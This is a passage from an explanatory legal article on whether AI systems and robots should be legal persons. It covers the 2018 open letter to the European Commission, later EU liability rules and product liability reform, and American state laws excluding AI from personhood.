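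Refusing to create electronic persons therefore leaves much of the gap open. It does avoid making the liability shield easier to get, since each LLC needs its own paperwork, while a law creating electronic persons might make every new copy of a program a person automatically. A more complete answer would be to require insurance for the dangerous activity, whether a person, a company or software carries it out, which is close to what Judge Fuld recommended for taxis. Legislators could also close the LLC route by changing the statutes, as Bayern acknowledges.

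### Recent proposals

Newer proposals differ mainly in who or what would hold the money. *Examining Batenka's Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, a forum post, criticises a framework that would grant personality to an AI model by degrees. The more capacities a model could demonstrate, the broader its status would be and the more it would shield its developer from liability. Developers would then have a reason to release more autonomous systems, as the post points out. Delvaux's draft had the same flaw because it proposed to reduce other people's responsibility as a robot's autonomy grew. The critics' objection applies more strongly to this framework than to the other recent proposals, because the developer's liability would shrink whether or not the model had any money.

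The 2025 proposal would register ownerless AI agents, much as maritime law deals with ships, and make the individual system the defendant. It is meant for cases where nobody else can be found, so it takes less away from victims, but registration alone would not provide money to compensate them.

Arbel and colleagues would give the assets to an algorithmic corporation, which might use many copies and several models. They distinguish two problems of identity. "Thin" identification connects an AI system's action to a human being who may have to answer for it. "Thick" identification picks out a stable unit with coherent goals, which the law can influence directly. They solve the first problem by requiring human owners, which rules out Bayern's company without members.

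Their solution to the second is property. Whatever their goals, AI systems need money, energy and, above all, computing power. The system that manages a corporation would have reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals, since others might waste the corporation's resources or break the law in its name. Corporations that chose badly would run out of money and disappear. Those that remained would take precautions against losing resources in court.

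That argument has the same weakness as the small fund. A corporation with €50,000 would not spend €5,000 on the boiler precaution, however well it understood the law. The managing system might prefer one large corporation that ran all the copies, but the human owners would decide how many to set up. Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough, and they discuss legal mandates. To meet the liability-shield objection, a mandate would have to require each corporation to hold enough capital or insurance to cover the risks it takes, or leave the owners liable for any shortfall.

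Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, takes the most cautious position. He thinks most legal systems could make AI systems persons but should not do so now, and he repeats the warning that holding a car liable is useless if the car owns nothing. In the near term, he prefers traceable code, strict duties of oversight and compulsory financial security. If AI systems need a corporate structure, he would accept one whose limits on liability are transparent and subject to the rules that bind other companies. The company would then own the assets, and its victims would be no worse protected than those of any other company. After the New York taxi cases, that is only modest reassurance, and compulsory financial security would matter more to victims than the corporate form.

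## What did the 2018 open letter argue, and what have lawmakers done since?

The best-known protest against electronic persons is an open letter to the European Commission dated 5 April 2018. Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois and a member of the ethics committee of France's national research centre, wrote it in March, according to RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The Commission was drafting its first strategy on AI and robotics. In an appeal for signatures on the website of the technology fair SIDO Lyon (2018), Nevejans wrote that the strategy might include legal personality for autonomous robots and that she wanted to prevent this.

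Nevejans had opposed electronic personhood before Parliament voted on it. The Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned her to assess Delvaux's draft, and in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016) she urged members to resist calls for a legal personality "based on science fiction".

The letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries when Politico reported on it on 11 April 2018 (Delcker, 2018, *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*), and 257 by 8 June. The signatories included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives, as well as roboticists such as Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor at the University of Sheffield, and Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory (TechSPARK, 2018, *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity*).

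Only people who agree with an open letter sign it, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of what most experts thought. Some signatories may also have objected less strongly than the letter suggests. One of them wrote on the RENFORCE Blog that Parliament should have drafted option (f) more cautiously and studied robotics more thoroughly first.

### Did Parliament misjudge liability and robots?

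The 2018 open letter, reprinted in full in UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, supports European rules for robots and AI and opposes only option (f), electronic personhood. The signatories' first complaint is that Parliament justified electronic personhood by falsely claiming that nobody could prove liability for damage caused by autonomous, self-learning robots.

Parliament's recitals come close to that claim, but the signatories do not explain how a victim would prove her case. At a seminar in Utrecht that May, two speakers suggested that one could still trace the human involvement in a robot's actions. That is not enough for a negligence claim. The woman whose hip the care robot broke can easily show who built the robot and who used it, but she would have difficulty showing that one of them was careless.

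Nevejans acknowledged this difficulty in her 2016 study, writing that civil liability law might be hard to apply where damage "cannot be easily traced back to human error", and that whole chapters of that law might need rethinking. She could acknowledge this and still oppose electronic personhood, but the letter would have been more persuasive if its signatories had admitted the problem and proposed another solution.

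The signatories also thought Parliament overestimated even the most advanced robots, misunderstood self-learning and based its idea of robots on science fiction and sensational news stories. Sharkey cited Sophia, a humanoid show robot that had become a citizen of Saudi Arabia and opened the Munich Security Conference. He told Politico that lawmakers believed what they saw because they were not engineers. The criticism was reasonable in 2018, when Delcker could describe the best systems as good at a single narrow task, such as playing Go or recognising images.

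This part of the letter is much weaker now, because AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they can work in large teams with little supervision. But electronic persons have not become more useful to victims. A more capable agent can also do more damage, and if its fund stays the same size, its victims will be worse off.

### Does any existing kind of legal person fit?

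The signatories rejected three models for a robot's status on legal grounds. They wrote that if lawmakers modelled it on a human being, the robot would have human rights, such as rights to dignity, pay and citizenship, and that this would conflict with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights.

Lawmakers can easily avoid this result by giving the robot a duty to pay and no such rights. Supporters of the proposal wanted something like a company's status. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Politico that this status would not mean a robot could marry another robot. Some rights might still follow from it, even though Parliament had dropped them from Delvaux's draft. The European Convention protects the property of companies as well as human beings, so a robot that owned a fund might claim the same protection, though that is far from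 a right to dignity.

The signatories rejected the company model because a company has people who represent and direct it, and a robot does not. This objection is serious for a robot with no owner, and Bryson, Diamantis and Grant had the same worry about such robots. But most robots have an owner or operator, and lawmakers could require every electronic person to have a human representative. Delvaux told Politico that a robot would remain a machine "with a human backing it".

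The last model is the trust, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. The signatories considered trusts too complex, said they would not solve the question of liability, and objected that they would still need a human trustee. This last objection is hard to reconcile with their complaint about companies, which was that a robot has no human behind it. They may have meant that if a human has to manage the robot's affairs anyway, making the robot a person achieves nothing. The Expert Group later made a similar point more clearly when it called personality for a well-funded robot a formality.

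### Who would benefit?

Nevejans and Sharkey separately argued that manufacturers would use electronic persons to escape liability, a claim that does not appear in the letter. "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers," Nevejans told Politico. Sharkey called Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility".

Nevejans's prediction holds only if the robot's liability replaces the manufacturer's, which Parliament had not decided. Sharkey's remark is also about motives, and the evidence on those is mixed. Delcker reported that some manufacturers and their affiliates supported the change, but the German engineering association VDMA had opposed it in 2016. Patrick Schwarzkopf, who ran its robotics department, said that electronic persons might come in 50 years but not in 10, and that the framework would be very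 bureaucratic and stunt the development of robotics, according to Fortune (2016). The liability-shield objection does not depend on who lobbied for the proposal, because manufacturers could use the shield even if they had not asked for it. Many New York taxi owners used companies to limit their liability, though few of them can have asked for companies to be invented.

Delvaux answered the letter in a press release on 13 April. Hansens, in *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, reported her as saying that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. She complained that the experts had read only part of her report, which surprised her because some of them had contributed to the work behind it. She preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent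 the risk.

She was right about the adopted text, but her reply fits her own draft less well, because the draft would also have reduced other people's responsibility. She told Politico that she had mainly wanted to start a public debate, and that Parliament might conclude electronic personality was a bad idea.

Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, thought both sides of this debate were confusing legal agency with legal personhood. He points out that programs can already make bids, negotiate deals and conclude contracts in business. Pagallo (2018), in *Apples, oranges, robots*, argues that the law could treat such a program as an "accountable agent", whose dealings create rights and obligations for others, without making it a legal person. Enslaved people in ancient Rome did business this way, although Roman law classed them as things. A master could give an enslaved person a fund, the *peculium*,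 to trade with. Those who dealt with that person could generally claim against the master up to the value of the fund.

Pagallo accepts that the liability-shield argument has some strength, but he objects that a case against robot personhood does not settle whether robots could be accountable agents. He considers this an empirical question and suggests testing rules on a small scale, as Japan has done with robots in special zones. He does not recommend copying Roman law.

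His distinction is useful, but it does not remove the critics' worry. If the owner of a trading program could lose no more than a €50,000 fund, someone owed €200,000 from its trades would be €150,000 short, even though the program was not a legal person. Option (c) of the resolution raises the same problem. Lawmakers therefore need to watch for caps on liability as well as new legal persons.

### How did the EU institutions respond?

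Opposition within the EU's institutions began before the letter. In 2017, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that represents employers, workers and other groups, warned that legal status for robots would create a moral hazard, in which people take more risks because others bear the consequences. The developer of the boiler controllers, for example, would take more risks if it could not be sued.

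On 25 April 2018, twenty days after the letter's date, the Commission announced its approach to AI. Pagallo found no reference to electronic persons in it. The Commission instead promised ethical guidelines by the end of the year and guidance on the existing product liability directive by mid-2019. There is no direct evidence that the letter changed the Commission's plans, despite the close timing. Commissioner Moedas had been unenthusiastic about new rules in February 2017, and the advisory committee had already objected. In 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies also advised against legal personality.

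The European Parliament then changed its position. In October 2020, its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* stated that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members also wanted any change to the law to start by clarifying that AI systems have no legal personality. A resolution on intellectual property from the same day also opposed legal personality for AI, partly because it might weaken incentives for human creators.

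The 2020 liability resolution is better reasoned than the letter. Members accepted that tracing a harmful act back to a particular human decision could be very difficult or even impossible, but they pointed out that the law can avoid this problem by holding liable the people who create, maintain or control the risk. Parliament now favored making operators liable because of the same difficulty that it had treated in 2017 as a reason to consider new legal persons.

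Under the regulation that Parliament requested, operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable and would have needed insurance. Operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved that they had taken due care. No operator could have escaped liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously. If there were several operators, the victim could have claimed the whole amount from any of them. Under these rules, the woman with the broken hip would have had a defendant with money and would not have had to prove that the nursing home was at fault.

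Although Parliament rejected electronic personhood, it still limited liability. Its text capped an operator's strict liability at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property. Under these rules, someone who lost €2 million worth of property in a boiler accident would recover only half of that. The cap is an open one, of the kind Wagner prefers.

The Commission did not propose that regulation. In 2022, it proposed a weaker AI Liability Directive, which would still have required fault but made it easier to prove fault and the link between that fault and the harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the EU has no liability law specifically for AI.

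The main result of the European debate is a reform of product liability. Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 rules for products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Victims can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, they can generally claim from the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative.

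The new directive deals with much of what worried Parliament about the old one. When courts decide whether the care robot was defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after it was sold. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely.

The directive leaves some gaps. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available. The directive does not make the nursing home liable merely for operating the robot, and it does not cover damage to property used only for business. A worker injured by a faulty boiler controller could claim under it, but the factory's owner would need another legal basis to claim the cost of the boiler.

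### American laws against AI personhood

Several American states have gone further than the EU and passed laws that exclude AI from legal personhood. Between 2022 and 1 September 2026, lawmakers introduced such bills in 12 states, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee enacted them, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026).

The four laws differ in strength. Idaho's 2022 statute, quoted in Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), provides that AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment "shall not be granted personhood". Utah's 2024 statute forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. North Dakota's 2023 act, *House Bill No. 1361* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly), only excludes AI from the state code's general definition of "person". Liebman points out that this does not itself prohibit AI personhood.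 Tennessee's law, which the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy dates to April 2026, also uses a definition.

Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but it got no further than the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). Ohio also has a bill, but Trau reported in November that the state was unlikely to adopt any AI rules before the end of the year (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

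The Regulatory Review objects that every such law closes the question permanently, but a state legislature can repeal its own statutes. The commentary in AI Frontiers argues more carefully that these laws may be hard to undo and could prevent states from trying a limited legal status that would hold AI agents to account. It concedes that today's language models probably don't warrant legal personhood. AI systems already have no rights or duties under American law, so the bans mainly stop judges from recognising AI persons on their own initiative.

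Liability is only one of the sponsors' concerns. Tammy Nichols, who introduced Idaho's bill, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. She later told Kalantry that the state wanted to protect human rights and individual accountability (*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, 2025). Tennessee's sponsors cited robot chief executives and chatbots on election ballots, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). In Ohio, Thaddeus Claggett invoked the doctrine that only humans are made in the image of God. In October 2026, Pope Leo XIV gave a reason closer to the liability-shield objection, warning that legal personhood for AI risks obscuring human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*).

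Banning AI personhood does not by itself make anyone else liable for harm an AI causes. None of the four enacted laws stops a developer from arguing that it was not at fault for harm its system caused. The laws also don't change the rules for ordinary companies, so they may not prevent someone from putting software in charge of one, as Bayern proposes.

Some newer bills address personhood and responsibility together. Those in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin state that an AI system cannot bear responsibility for harm, which would rule out an electronic person of the kind in option (f). In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill under which AI could be neither a person nor a shield from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

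California has barred the defence without mentioning personhood. In October 2025, its governor signed a bill that applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This would defeat an argument like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot.

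But the section lets defendants present other evidence about causation and foreseeability. In a negligence claim, the care robot's maker could not blame the robot but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen how the robot would learn to lift patients. The victim might then lose unless she could rely on strict liability.
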